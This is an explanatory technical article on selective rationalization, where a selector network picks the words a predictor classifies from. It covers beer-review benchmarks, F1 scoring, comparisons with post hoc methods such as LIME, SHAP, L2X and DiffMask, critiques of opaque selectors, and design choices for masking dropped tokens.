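# Selective Rationalization in Text Classification: Learning Which Words a Classifier May Use

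## What selective rationalization is

Selective rationalization is a way of building a text classifier so that a person can see which words each of its decisions is based on. It uses two neural networks. The first, the selector, reads the whole text and marks some of its words. The second, the predictor, receives only the marked words and outputs the label. The marked words, called the rationale, serve as the explanation. The method goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, and papers often call it RNP, after that title. Another common name is rationale extraction, which *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) treats as a synonym.

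"Rationale" has a broader meaning elsewhere. In their survey of the field, *From outputs to insights*, Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) distinguish extractive rationales, which are a subset of the input text, from abstractive ones, which a model writes freely. Selective rationalization produces only extractive rationales.

### The classifier underneath

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, and the name of the class is called the label. To prepare a text for a neural network, software splits it into tokens (mostly words and punctuation marks, sometimes pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network combines these vectors through several layers of arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called parameters, and outputs a probability for each label.

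To set the parameters, the developer needs a training set, which is a collection of texts with their correct labels, and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a film review that a small classifier rates as positive with probability 0.70. If the review is positive, the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If it is negative, the correct label got a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is about 1.2. The loss is 0 when the correct label gets a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The training algorithm computes how the loss would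 change with each parameter, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training set.

A network trained like this can be very accurate without its user knowing which words mattered. Even the small network that Lei and colleagues chose for predicting ratings had 323,000 parameters, and nobody can find the reason for a prediction by looking at any one of them. One remedy is to compute a post hoc explanation, which is produced afterwards and leaves the classifier unchanged. Selective rationalization instead changes the classifier so that it uses only a few words to make its prediction.

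### One review, from text to label

One example is the ten-word beer review "the pour is a gorgeous amber but it smells stale". The task is to judge whether the writer liked the beer's appearance, and the correct label is positive.

The selector reads all ten words and gives each one a probability of belonging to the rationale. In the standard scheme that *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes, a random draw using these probabilities then determines which words are kept. The result is the mask, a list with a one for each token passed to the predictor and a zero for every other token.

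| Token | the | pour | is | a | gorgeous | amber | but | it | smells | stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor gets "gorgeous amber". Suppose it gives the positive label a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11. If the selector had kept "smells stale" instead, the predictor would have had no information about the beer's looks, and an even guess of 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.69. Training pushes the selector towards the choice with the lower loss.

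The right words depend on the question. If the question is about the smell of the same beer, the label becomes negative and the words to keep are "smells stale". Experimenters therefore usually train a separate pair of networks for each aspect.

In symbols, the text is a sequence of n tokens, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and the mask is m ∈ {0,1}ⁿ, here (0,0,0,0,1,1,0,0,0,0). The rationale is

z = m ⊙ x = (m₁x₁, …, mₙxₙ),

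where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Each xᵢ is a vector, so multiplying by one leaves it as it was and multiplying by zero turns it into a row of zeros. In this form the kept tokens also stay in their old positions, with blanks around them. The prediction is f(z), where f is the predictor. The tokens left out, (1 − m) ⊙ x, form the complement, and the share of tokens kept is the selection rate, which in the example is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Many papers call this share the sparsity. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, write the same definitions in capital letters. Anyone who goes back to Lei and colleagues should watch the letter z, which in their formulas is the mask itself.

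Multiplying tokens outside the rationale by zero guarantees that they contribute nothing to the prediction. Post hoc methods lack this guarantee, which *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls "certification of exclusion". In the beer review, the predictor would output the same 0.9 if the last word were "fresh", provided the mask stayed the same. But the selector did read the last word, and a different ending might have led it to keep different words.

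### From human marks to learned ones

Developers usually have labels for their training texts but no human marks showing which words support those labels. For example, each beer review has a label for the beer's appearance, but nobody has underlined "gorgeous amber". The selector has to learn from the labels alone which words to keep, under an objective that favours accurate predictions from short, connected selections. Mendez Guzman and colleagues call this unsupervised rationalization, a slightly confusing name because training still uses labels. In what they call supervised rationalization, the training data also includes human marks.

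The human marks came first, and they had a different purpose. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted more accurate classifiers from fewer labelled texts. They proposed that a person labelling a film review could also highlight the phrases that justify the label, which they called rationales. For each review, their program made copies, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. Training required the classifier, a support vector machine (an older, non-neural method), to classify each copy with less confidence than the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights on only half of those reviews, it reached 91.7%.

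The extra work was manageable, taking most annotators about twice as long. The amount they marked varied considerably, with the four annotators averaging from 5 to more than 11 phrases per review.

Zaidan and colleagues found, as a side result, that a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases cut out. The test reviews had no highlights, so the first classifier was trained on snippets but had to judge whole reviews. This mismatch does not arise in selective rationalization, where the predictor gets snippets both in training and in use.

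In 2016, Lei and colleagues made the highlights an output of their system. Their selector learned to mark words without marked examples, and on beer reviews up to 96% of the words it chose were in sentences about the right aspect. The system predicted star ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rather than classes, and its loss was the squared difference between the predicted and true ratings. Later work recast the task as classifying reviews as positive or negative, with cross-entropy as the loss.

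Researchers also differ on what a rationale explains. For Lei and colleagues, it justifies a network's prediction, and the chosen words should lead to nearly the same output as the full text would. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call the method "data-centric" and say it is meant to explain the connection between a text and its label, whatever model does the predicting. This difference affects training less than the descriptions suggest, because both groups compare the predictor's output with the true label. It matters more when someone has to decide whether a rationale is evidence about the network's prediction or about the connection between text and label.

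### The changing names of the two networks

Papers use many names for the same two networks, and "encoder" can mean either one. The 2016 paper uses it for the network that predicts, and the 2024 survey uses it for the network that selects.

| Source | Network that selects | Network that predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | generator | encoder |
| *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* | rationale generator | predictor |
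| Mendez Guzman and colleagues | encoder | decoder |
| Liu and colleagues, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* | generator | predictor |
| Liu and colleagues, *Breaking Free from MMI* | extractor | predictor |
| *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* | rationale selector | classifier |
| *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* | proposal network | classification network |

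The generator only selects which words of the input text to keep. The term "generator" can also mislead, because most people now connect it with systems that write text.

### The beer reviews

Most experiments in the field use reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where people rate beers. The collection comes from *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, by McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky. It holds 1,586,259 reviews of 66,051 beers by 33,387 users, and each review has free text and five ratings: look, smell, taste, feel and an overall score. Papers on rationalization usually say appearance, aroma and palate for look, smell and feel. The reviews date from January 1998 to November 2011 and have a median length of 126 words, according to Stanford's *Web data* page.

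The ratings supply the labels, but checking a selector's choices also requires knowing which parts of a review concern which aspect. That information comes from McAuley and colleagues, who obtained aspect labels for all 9,245 sentences in 1,000 reviews. In one sample review, "Medium thick body with low carbonation" is labeled as feel. The researchers first used anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who agreed with the researchers' own labels in only about 30% of cases, for a kappa of 0.11 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). They then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Working independently for about 40 hours, these two reached a kappa of 0.93.

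Lei and colleagues report 994 annotated reviews and use them only for testing. The ratings of a beer's different aspects tend to rise and fall together, so for training they selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect to get examples in which the ratings were less correlated.

Sentence labels are a coarse way to judge single words. The ten-word review above is one sentence about two aspects, so under sentence labels, all ten words would count as correct for appearance, including "smells stale".

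BeerAdvocate has since asked for the data to be taken down, and Stanford no longer offers it, which affects anyone who plans to repeat these experiments. Newer papers often add a second source. Liu and colleagues, for instance, also test on hotel reviews, where the human marks are again in the test set.

### Precision, recall and F1

Human annotations on the test reviews provide a way to measure how closely the selector agrees with people. For example, people might mark 10 tokens of a review as evidence, and the selector might keep 8, including 6 of those 10.

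Precision is the share of the selected tokens that people also marked: 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the human-marked tokens that the selector found: 6/10 = 0.60. F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average is. A selector therefore can't get a high F1 from precision or recall alone. In the same review, a selector that kept a single correct token would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10, but its F1 would be only 0.18.

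The selection rate should be reported with these figures because it limits them. If a selector keeps 8 tokens where people marked 10, its recall cannot exceed 0.80, even if people marked all 8. Liu and colleagues report that human marks cover roughly 10% to 20% of the tokens in their datasets, and tune their selectors to keep about 15%. Lei and colleagues report precision and the percentage of words selected, but not recall. Their precision counts a word as correct if it appears anywhere in a sentence about the right aspect, so it is not comparable with a score against word-by-word marks.

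Even two F1 scores on the same data may not be comparable. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports a precision of 83.9%, a recall of 71.2% and an F1 of 72.8% for the standard method on beer appearance, but the F1 formula gives 77.0% for that precision and recall. Computing F1 for each review and then averaging would produce a gap like this, although that explanation is a guess from the numbers. The corresponding figures from Liu and colleagues (75.0%, 59.7% and an F1 of 66.5%) do fit the formula. A four-point difference is as large as many of the improvements reported in this field, so recalculating F1 from precision and recall is worthwhile before comparing scores from two papers.

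## Choosing between a built-in rationale and an explanation after training

A high F1 score shows that a selector agrees with people about which words are evidence, but it doesn't measure how those words relate to the classifier's decision. The classifier may have received only the highlighted words, as in selective rationalization. Or it may have read the whole text, with a separate program working out afterwards which words mattered, as in post hoc explanation. The results look the same, and even specialists categorize the methods inconsistently. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites the same selector papers as examples of self-explaining models and, a page later, of post hoc methods.

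### Scoring the words for an existing classifier

Suppose a trained classifier c reads an entire beer review and outputs a probability that the writer liked the beer's appearance. Most post hoc methods explain that output by giving each word a score.

Gradient methods compute |∂c(x)/∂xᵢ|, which is how fast c's output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. This takes only one backward pass through the network. But the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing "stale" with "fresh" is not a tiny change.

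LIME makes many altered copies of the text, records c's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. If the probability drops whenever "gorgeous" is missing, "gorgeous" gets a large weight. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory, by measuring what each word adds to many combinations of the others. Both methods treat c as a black box, using only its outputs, but they are slow. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports that they run the classifier thousands of times for every text explained.

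Many networks already compute attention weights, so using them as an explanation takes no extra computation. The weights determine how strongly each token's vector counts when the network combines the vectors into one. However, according to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, a token with a low weight can still have a large effect on the prediction, and very different sets of weights can produce the same prediction.

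A more direct test is erasure, which means removing words and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Its flaw is that it can discard inputs the model used, because they seem unnecessary once the prediction is known. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) call this hindsight bias in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models*. They trained a small network to judge whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, a single 8 alone also produces a yes, so a search for the smallest sufficient subset keeps one 8 and discards the rest. But the network was right on more than 99% of the test rows, which it could not have done without counting both digits.

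### Learning a mask for a classifier that stays fixed

Two post hoc methods look much more like selective rationalization, because they train a network to produce masks.

L2X, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, works as follows. The developer runs c on a collection of texts and records its probabilities. No human labels are necessary. A selector then picks k words from each text, and a new network q, which sees only those words, tries to reproduce the probabilities that c gave to the full text. Training adjusts the selector and q together to reduce

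−Σ_y c(y | x) ln q(y | m ⊙ x),

where the sum runs over the possible labels y. This is cross-entropy again, with c's probabilities in place of the correct label. The classifier c never changes. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out, q is in effect a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a film-review classifier with an accuracy of 90%. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X selected ten words from each. Given only those ten words, with the rest blanked out, the classifier assigned the same label as it did to the full review in over 90% of cases. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read whole reviews.

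DiffMask, from De Cao and colleagues, does without the surrogate. Small add-on networks read the internal layers of c and decide which tokens to drop. The program replaces the dropped tokens with a learned filler vector b and runs c again on the result:

x̂ᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)b.

Training minimizes the number of ones in the mask while keeping c(x̂) within a set distance of c(x). Filler replaces the removed words because a row of zeros may itself affect the output of a network that was never trained on one.

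DiffMask counters hindsight bias by reading c's internal layers. Its add-on networks have to decide what to mask from what c has computed so far, and they learn one rule for the whole dataset instead of searching each text for a subset that happens to work. In the digit task, DiffMask kept every digit when it had access to only the first layer, where c had not yet processed which digits to compare. One layer later, it kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the rest. De Cao and colleagues also applied DiffMask to BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned for sentiment. Masking 46.3% of the input tokens barely changed the model's F1 score, which was 38.3%, compared with 37.9% without masking.

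### One review, two different answers

The difference from selective rationalization is clearest when the existing classifier is wrong. The ten-word beer review, for example, has a positive label for appearance. Suppose c has wrongly learned to count smell as well, and gives the positive label a probability of only 0.3.

Selective rationalization compares its predictor with the correct label, while L2X compares its surrogate with c. As before, suppose the predictor gives the positive label 0.9 when it sees "gorgeous amber" and 0.5 for "smells stale". Suppose the surrogate gives 0.9 and 0.3 for the same two phrases.

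| Words kept | Loss in selective rationalization | Loss in L2X |
|---|---|---|
| gorgeous amber | 0.11 | 1.64 |
| smells stale | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Selective rationalization favours "gorgeous amber", which explains why the label is positive, while L2X favours "smells stale", which explains why the classifier c got it wrong. A developer who wants to repair c needs the L2X mask, and would learn nothing about the fault from the selective rationalization mask.

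| | Selective rationalization | L2X | DiffMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training target | correct label | c's output on the full text | c's output on the full text |
| Network that reads the masked text | predictor | surrogate | c itself |
| Network that makes the decision in use | predictor, from the kept words | c, from the full text | c, from the full text |
| Effect on the classifier in use | replaces it | none | none |

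According to De Cao and colleagues, selective rationalization minimises the error on the task while limiting the number of words kept, whereas DiffMask minimises the number of words kept while limiting the change in an existing model's output.

A developer can easily mix the two approaches by accident, by freezing c and training only a selector on top of it, with the correct labels as the target. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022) include this among four ways of training a selector, and warn that the result explains the new combination of selector and c, not c itself. In the beer example, the selector would learn to pass "gorgeous amber" to c, which would now answer correctly, but the highlighted words would not explain why c fails on the full review.

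Chen and colleagues derived L2X as a way to find the words that carry the most information about the response. Covert and colleagues show that this interpretation holds only if c gives the true probability of each label for the full text and the surrogate gives the true probability for every selection. A real classifier with 90% accuracy does not meet the first condition, so L2X is more accurately described as finding words from which the surrogate can imitate c.

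### What certification of exclusion covers

Certification of exclusion, the guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, has a short proof. Writing g for the selector, the mask is m = g(x) and the system's output is f(g(x) ⊙ x). Now change one word outside the rationale and call the new text x′. If the selector returns the same mask, then

g(x′) ⊙ x′ = g(x) ⊙ x,

because the texts differ only at a position that the mask multiplies by zero. The predictor therefore gets the same input and gives the same output. This holds for any predictor, however large or opaque, and nobody has to run an experiment to confirm it.

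The limit is visible in the formula, where x appears twice. A word can affect the prediction directly, by reaching the predictor, or indirectly, by changing the mask. The certificate rules out only the direct route. Here is how that might go with the ten-word review:

| Review | Rationale | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| the pour is a gorgeous amber but it smells stale | gorgeous amber | 0.9 |
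| the pour is a gorgeous amber but it smells fresh | gorgeous amber | 0.9 |
| the bottle is a gorgeous amber but it smells stale | smells stale | 0.5 |

Both changed words were outside the original rationale, but only the second change, from "pour" to "bottle", altered the mask. It turned praise for the beer into praise for the glass. The selector has to keep some words, so it selected others, and the prediction fell to an even guess. This reaction is sensible, but a person looking at the highlighted "gorgeous amber" in the first row could not tell that the prediction depended on "pour".

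Two details of the implementation can weaken even the direct guarantee. Some systems use weights between 0 and 1 instead of a strict mask, and any weight above zero lets information through, as De Cao and colleagues note. Others draw several masks and average the predictions. In the notation of Senetaire and colleagues, the output is then

p(y | x) = Σ_m p(y | m ⊙ x) p(m | x),

and every word that appears in at least one of the masks may contribute. The certificate applies to each mask separately and not to the average.

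A built-in rationale guarantees that the predictor read only the selected words. The guarantee does not cover why the selector chose them. L2X gives the same guarantee for its surrogate, but the decisions come from a separate classifier that reads every word.

### The objection that the selector is opaque

The main criticism of selective rationalization is that the selector can decide on a label using words it leaves out of the rationale, then pass the classifier other words that lead to that label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate this with an invented review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews, and its developers have trained it to imitate human highlighters,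 who would avoid giving such a reason. It then decides on negative because of "Iran" and passes on "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, although "Iran" was never in the rationale.

The system is supposed to select words and then predict from them. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the selector has already made the prediction, and the predictor only repeats it. They call this a dominant selector. A user who wanted to dispute the decision would end up arguing about the selected word, "disappointed".

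Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) show how to build such a system on purpose in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and labels it positive or negative. A small program then passes on the three most positive words if the label is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative. A predictor learns to label the text from those three words. A single network then learns to imitate the classifier and the program together, and replaces them as the selector. (In a cruder version, the number of words passed on reveals the label.) The finished system looks like any other selective rationalizer, and its highlights look reasonable. With a mixed text such as the beer review, it could highlight either "gorgeous amber" or "smells stale", depending on a decision that nobody can inspect.

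They also compare a rationale to the vector passed to the final layer of an ordinary classifier. Each is the only input to the part of the model that makes the prediction. Nobody accepts the vector as an explanation, since the layers that produce it are opaque. A rationale is easier to read, but it comes from an equally opaque network.

A constructed example shows only that the problem is possible. To see how real selectors behave, Zheng and colleagues trained two rationale models on sentences from film reviews with five sentiment classes. One used the training method of Lei and colleagues, and the other was a later design with weights between 0 and 1. They then replaced single words with close synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice". Human checkers judged that 91 of 100 sampled replacements left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 the same rationale was still adequate. When a replacement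 left the model's prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed in about 23% of cases for the first model and 34% for the second. In the second model, which was more accurate, over 70% of the changes in selection happened at words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away.

This is good evidence that words outside the rationale influence which words are selected for it, but weaker evidence that the rationales were wrong, because a sentence can contain more than one adequate rationale. Zheng and colleagues also showed graduate students who knew machine learning ten of the model's real decisions, then asked them to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, while guessing would give 40 on average. A test this small could fail to detect a modest ability to match them, and the researchers did not test the students on explanations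 from a post hoc method for comparison.

In a more recent master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) trained BERT-based selectors and predictors to judge whether a document supports or refutes a claim. The task requires the claim, which is part of the input; a classifier given only the document reached 56% accuracy, close to chance. Yet some of the systems reached 75% to 77% even though the selector passed only 2% to 4% of the claim to the predictor. The selector must therefore have done the judging. In other training runs of the same system, which differed only in their random starting values, the selector passed on more than 90% of the claim, so the design alone does not determine which outcome a developer will get.

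### How defenders answer

Liu and colleagues see a rationale as an explanation of the data, not of one model. On that view, a hidden decision inside the selector does little harm as long as the highlighted words are the evidence for the label. This argument works for someone studying a dataset, but it does not help a person who wants to know why a particular model rejected their application.

They also treat the findings of Zheng and colleagues as a training fault that a developer can correct. They argue that the way a selector chooses words can create a link between an uninformative word and the label that isn't in the data, and that the predictor then learns this link. If training removes such links, the predictor has to rely on real evidence. This corrects selectors that pass on meaningless tokens, but not the version in which a hidden classifier picks the three most positive words. Those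 words are real evidence for a positive label, so no check on the link between words and labels would flag them.

Holvoet's thesis partly supports the defenders. Holvoet gave the selected words to a second predictor, trained separately on full texts. In the best ordinary run that kept 10% of the tokens, the system's own predictor scored 87% on the validation texts and the separate one 84%, so the separate predictor could use most of the evidence. When Holvoet deliberately trained a system to leave out the claim, its own predictor still scored 82%, but the separate one fell to 49%. A developer can therefore use this test to detect the worst cases. But a selector would also pass if it chose plausible words that concealed the real reason for its choice, because any predictor could infer the label from a word like "disappointed".

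Critics of built-in rationales disagree about the remedy. Zheng and colleagues want a selector that people can understand to choose the words before the classifier makes its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg propose the reverse order, which they call predict-select-verify. A classifier first decides from the full text, so the selector cannot influence the decision. The selector then looks for a subset of words that leads the same classifier to the same decision, and the program checks that it does. The selected words count as supporting evidence, but not necessarily all of it. This is a post hoc explanation, so the most developed criticism of built-in rationales supports explaining an unmodified classifier instead.

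The opacity objection applies to both approaches. L2X also has a neural selector that reads the whole text, trained jointly with a surrogate. Senetaire and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such joint training can lead the selector to encode the answer in its choice of words. Feeding the ten words back to the original classifier, as Chen and colleagues did, is a useful safeguard because that classifier never learned such a code. But a selector could still predict c's decision and then pick ten words that produce it, whether or not those words were the reason for it. DiffMask limits this by basing the mask on c's own layers, though its add-on networks are also learned.

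### The case for leaving the classifier alone

The strongest reason to prefer a post hoc method is that it can be applied to the model people use. If a bank or hospital already runs a classifier, training a selector and predictor from scratch produces a different model with different mistakes. The new model's rationales are not evidence of how the old model made its past decisions.

Selective rationalization often lowers accuracy, whereas a post hoc explanation cannot, since the classifier still reads the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results up to 2020 and expressed the loss as the relative increase in errors over a full-text classifier of the same architecture. On this measure, a 22% increase raises an error rate of 10% to 12.2%. For the method of Lei and colleagues, errors rose by 22% on film reviews and 38% on beer reviews. For a later method the figures were 13% and 14%, and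 on one sentiment dataset there was no loss. The architectures vary across the collection, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods.

In Holvoet's experiments, the full-text BERT model reached 92% accuracy on the test set. The ordinary selective systems with the best validation accuracy reached 84% when they kept 10% of the tokens and 89% when they kept 20%. A system that Holvoet also trained to agree with a separate full-text classifier about the selected words reached 90% when it kept 20%. Accuracy also depended on the starting values. When the ordinary systems kept 10% of the tokens, their validation accuracy ranged from 78% to 87% between runs.

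A built-in rationale does not always reduce accuracy. Senetaire and colleagues made images that show a handwritten digit next to a piece of clothing, where the label depends only on the digit. Their built-in selectors predicted about as well as a classifier given the whole image, which scored 97%. With about 10% of the pixels selected, their best version also marked the clothing less often than LIME and SHAP did. That second result is harder to interpret because LIME and SHAP were explaining a different classifier, and if that classifier did use the clothing, marking it was correct.

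Post hoc methods can also support a kind of debugging that a single fixed rationale does not. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a news report about a fault in Siemens phones that a BERT classifier labeled as science and technology instead of business. They found that the classifier would have chosen business from the body of the report alone, and that adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to switch it to the wrong label. A developer investigating the error could therefore start with those words.

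But the method avoided retraining only if the classifier could already classify fragments of text sensibly, so Jacovi and Goldberg included randomly masked texts when they fine-tuned it. Without that preparation, a classifier's predictions on fragments may have little to do with how it classifies full texts. Zheng and colleagues object to the whole procedure for this reason. DiffMask's learned filler reduces the problem without changing the classifier, but it does not guarantee that masked texts resemble those the classifier was trained on.

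### Which conditions favour which method

If the classifier is already in use, or somebody is disputing one of its past decisions, only a post hoc method can explain what that classifier did. The choice of method depends mostly on access to the model and the number of texts to explain. LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's outputs and no training, which suits a handful of texts. L2X also needs only outputs, and once trained it explains each text in a single pass. In timing tests by Chen and colleagues, it explained 10,000 examples faster than LIME or SHAP, even with its training time included. Developers who use L2X should feed the selected words back to the original classifier, because agreement between L2X's surrogate model and the classifier proves little. DiffMask requires access to the internal layers and is better for finding out what the model was still using at a given stage.

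Selective rationalization is a reasonable choice for a new system, where the developer has labelled texts and no existing model to explain. It is especially useful when a person will review each decision and needs a short passage that is known to be the predictor's entire input. Using two networks also helps locate errors. If the rationale misses the relevant passage, the error is in the selector, and if the passage is right but the label is wrong, the error is in the predictor. The developer should also train a full-text classifier to measure how much accuracy the restriction loses, and should repeat the training with several starting values. The case for the method is stronger if the aim is to learn which passages in a dataset go with which labels, because the selector's hidden reasons then matter less. A developer can also combine the approaches by using post hoc scores to choose the words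 and then training a predictor on them.

Neither a built-in rationale nor an explanation after training is enough to show that a classifier obeys a rule against using certain information, such as an applicant's nationality. A post hoc importance score near zero does not prove that the classifier ignored a word, and a word that the mask leaves out may still have influenced which words the selector chose. Deleting the forbidden words before any network reads the text is safer, although other words may still reveal the same information.

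## Setting up the selector, the predictor and the objective

A developer has to decide what units the selector chooses, how it makes each choice, whether the selector and predictor share layers, and what the predictor receives in place of the dropped words. These decisions determine what information can reach the predictor. Training then minimizes the objective, which determines what the selector learns to select.

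### Words or sentences

Lei and colleagues let their selector decide on every word separately. Their average review has about 145 words, so it has 2¹⁴⁵, or about 4 × 10⁴³, possible masks. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), the selector chooses whole sentences instead. A text of ten sentences has only 1,024 possible masks, and every selected piece is readable.

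But sentences are a coarse unit. The ten-word beer review is a single sentence, so a sentence selector could keep all of it or none of it, and couldn't separate "smells stale" from "gorgeous amber". The better unit depends on the texts. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, describe a reading-comprehension dataset with texts of 336 tokens on average, where people marked whole sentences as evidence. In another of their datasets, the texts average 23.5 tokens and people marked about six tokens per text, so sentences would be too long to be useful there.

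*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a compromise in which the selector picks one unbroken chunk of a fixed length. The selector scores every position and starts the chunk at the highest-scoring one. With a length of two, the beer review has nine possible chunks. The length is exact and the selected words are always adjacent, but the selector cannot mark evidence in two separate places.

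### Independent or sequential choices

In the simplest selector, the probability of a mask is a product over the tokens:

p(m | x) = p(m₁ | x) × p(m₂ | x) × … × p(mₙ | x).

Each probability depends on the whole text, but the random draws are independent. Suppose the selector gives "gorgeous" and "amber" a probability of 0.5 each. It will keep both words a quarter of the time, neither word a quarter of the time, and only one of them half the time. A sequential selector replaces each factor with p(mₜ | x, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁), so that each draw takes the earlier ones into account. It could keep both words half the time and neither word otherwise.

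Lei and colleagues tried both. Their sequential selector had an extra layer to carry earlier choices forward, and its precision on the beer reviews was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points higher. It also learned faster, though the two versions ended with similar results. However, it has to choose the words one after another. Newer systems often draw them independently, as *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) does. The difference shrinks during training if the probabilities approach 0 or 1, because there is then little randomness left to coordinate.

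### Separate or shared encoders

Most layers in each network form an encoder, which turns each token into a vector that reflects its context. A small final layer then converts these vectors into selection probabilities in the selector, or into a label in the predictor. In the standard design, each network has its own encoder. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a single encoder twice, first on the full text to choose the words and then on the rationale to predict the label.

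The second run is essential because the vector for one word may contain information from every other word in the text, as Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. If the predictor reused the vectors from the first run, the one for "amber" could include information from "smells stale", and we could no longer guarantee that dropped words contribute nothing. The mask therefore has to act on the word vectors before an encoder mixes them.

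The argument for a shared encoder is that a predictor with its own encoder learns only from the words that an untrained selector happens to pass on, and may come to rely on meaningless ones. In experiments with separate encoders, Liu and colleagues found that the rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate, the size of its training steps, was about a fifth of the selector's. They concluded that the predictor normally learns too fast. A shared encoder keeps their learning coordinated without this tuning, and they report F1 scores up to 10.3% higher than those of the best earlier methods. They also prove that a shared encoder prevents the predictor from predicting labels from uninformative words, but the proof assumes that training has already reached the best possible solution, so it has little bearing on the early stages, when the predictor can come to rely on such words.

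### What the predictor sees in place of a dropped word

The formula z = m ⊙ x replaces dropped tokens with zeros. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) uses a recurrent network as the predictor. The network reads the tokens in order and updates a running summary after each one, including the zeroed tokens, so the summary can reflect how many tokens have been dropped so far.

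BERT processes all tokens at once and gets their order from position vectors added to the word vectors. Dai and Goebel zero the word vectors of dropped tokens before this addition, so the predictor still receives those tokens' position vectors. Its input shows that "gorgeous" was the fifth of ten words and that eight words are missing, but not what those words were. Jain and colleagues warn that zeroed vectors may hinder the training of networks like BERT, particularly if the developer leaves the lower layers unchanged.

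They delete the dropped tokens instead, so their predictor receives "gorgeous amber" as a complete two-word text. This preserves the order and number of the kept words but not their original positions. Deletion can also make separate words adjacent. If the selector kept "gorgeous" and "stale", the predictor would receive "gorgeous stale". Because a word cannot be partly deleted, deletion also rules out training methods that depend on how the loss changes as a mask value moves gradually from one to zero. Jain and colleagues avoid this difficulty by training the networks separately.

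A dropped token can also be replaced with a filler. Carton and colleagues use the placeholder that stood in for hidden words during BERT's original training. When they tested human-marked rationales on a BERT classifier trained only on full texts, the placeholder gave lower accuracy than deletion on all three of their datasets. After they trained the classifier on both full texts and rationales, the two methods performed almost identically. The choice should therefore matter less in selective rationalization, where the predictor trains on masked texts from the start, than when someone feeds fragments to an existing classifier.

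Paranjape and colleagues block attention to the dropped sentences in every layer and every attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel), because a single unblocked layer would let information from the dropped sentences flow into the kept ones.

| Treatment of dropped tokens | Predictor's input in the beer review | Original positions visible? | Length of the review visible? |
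|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | two words and eight blanks | yes | yes |
| Filler | two words and eight placeholders | yes | yes |
| Blocked attention | two words, at positions 5 and 6 | yes | only through an unblocked end marker |
| Deletion | two words | no, only their order | no |

A selector can vary the positions and number of the words it keeps, and a predictor can learn to infer the label from these instead of from the words themselves. Deleting the unselected words removes most of this information, but the predictor can still use the number of words kept.

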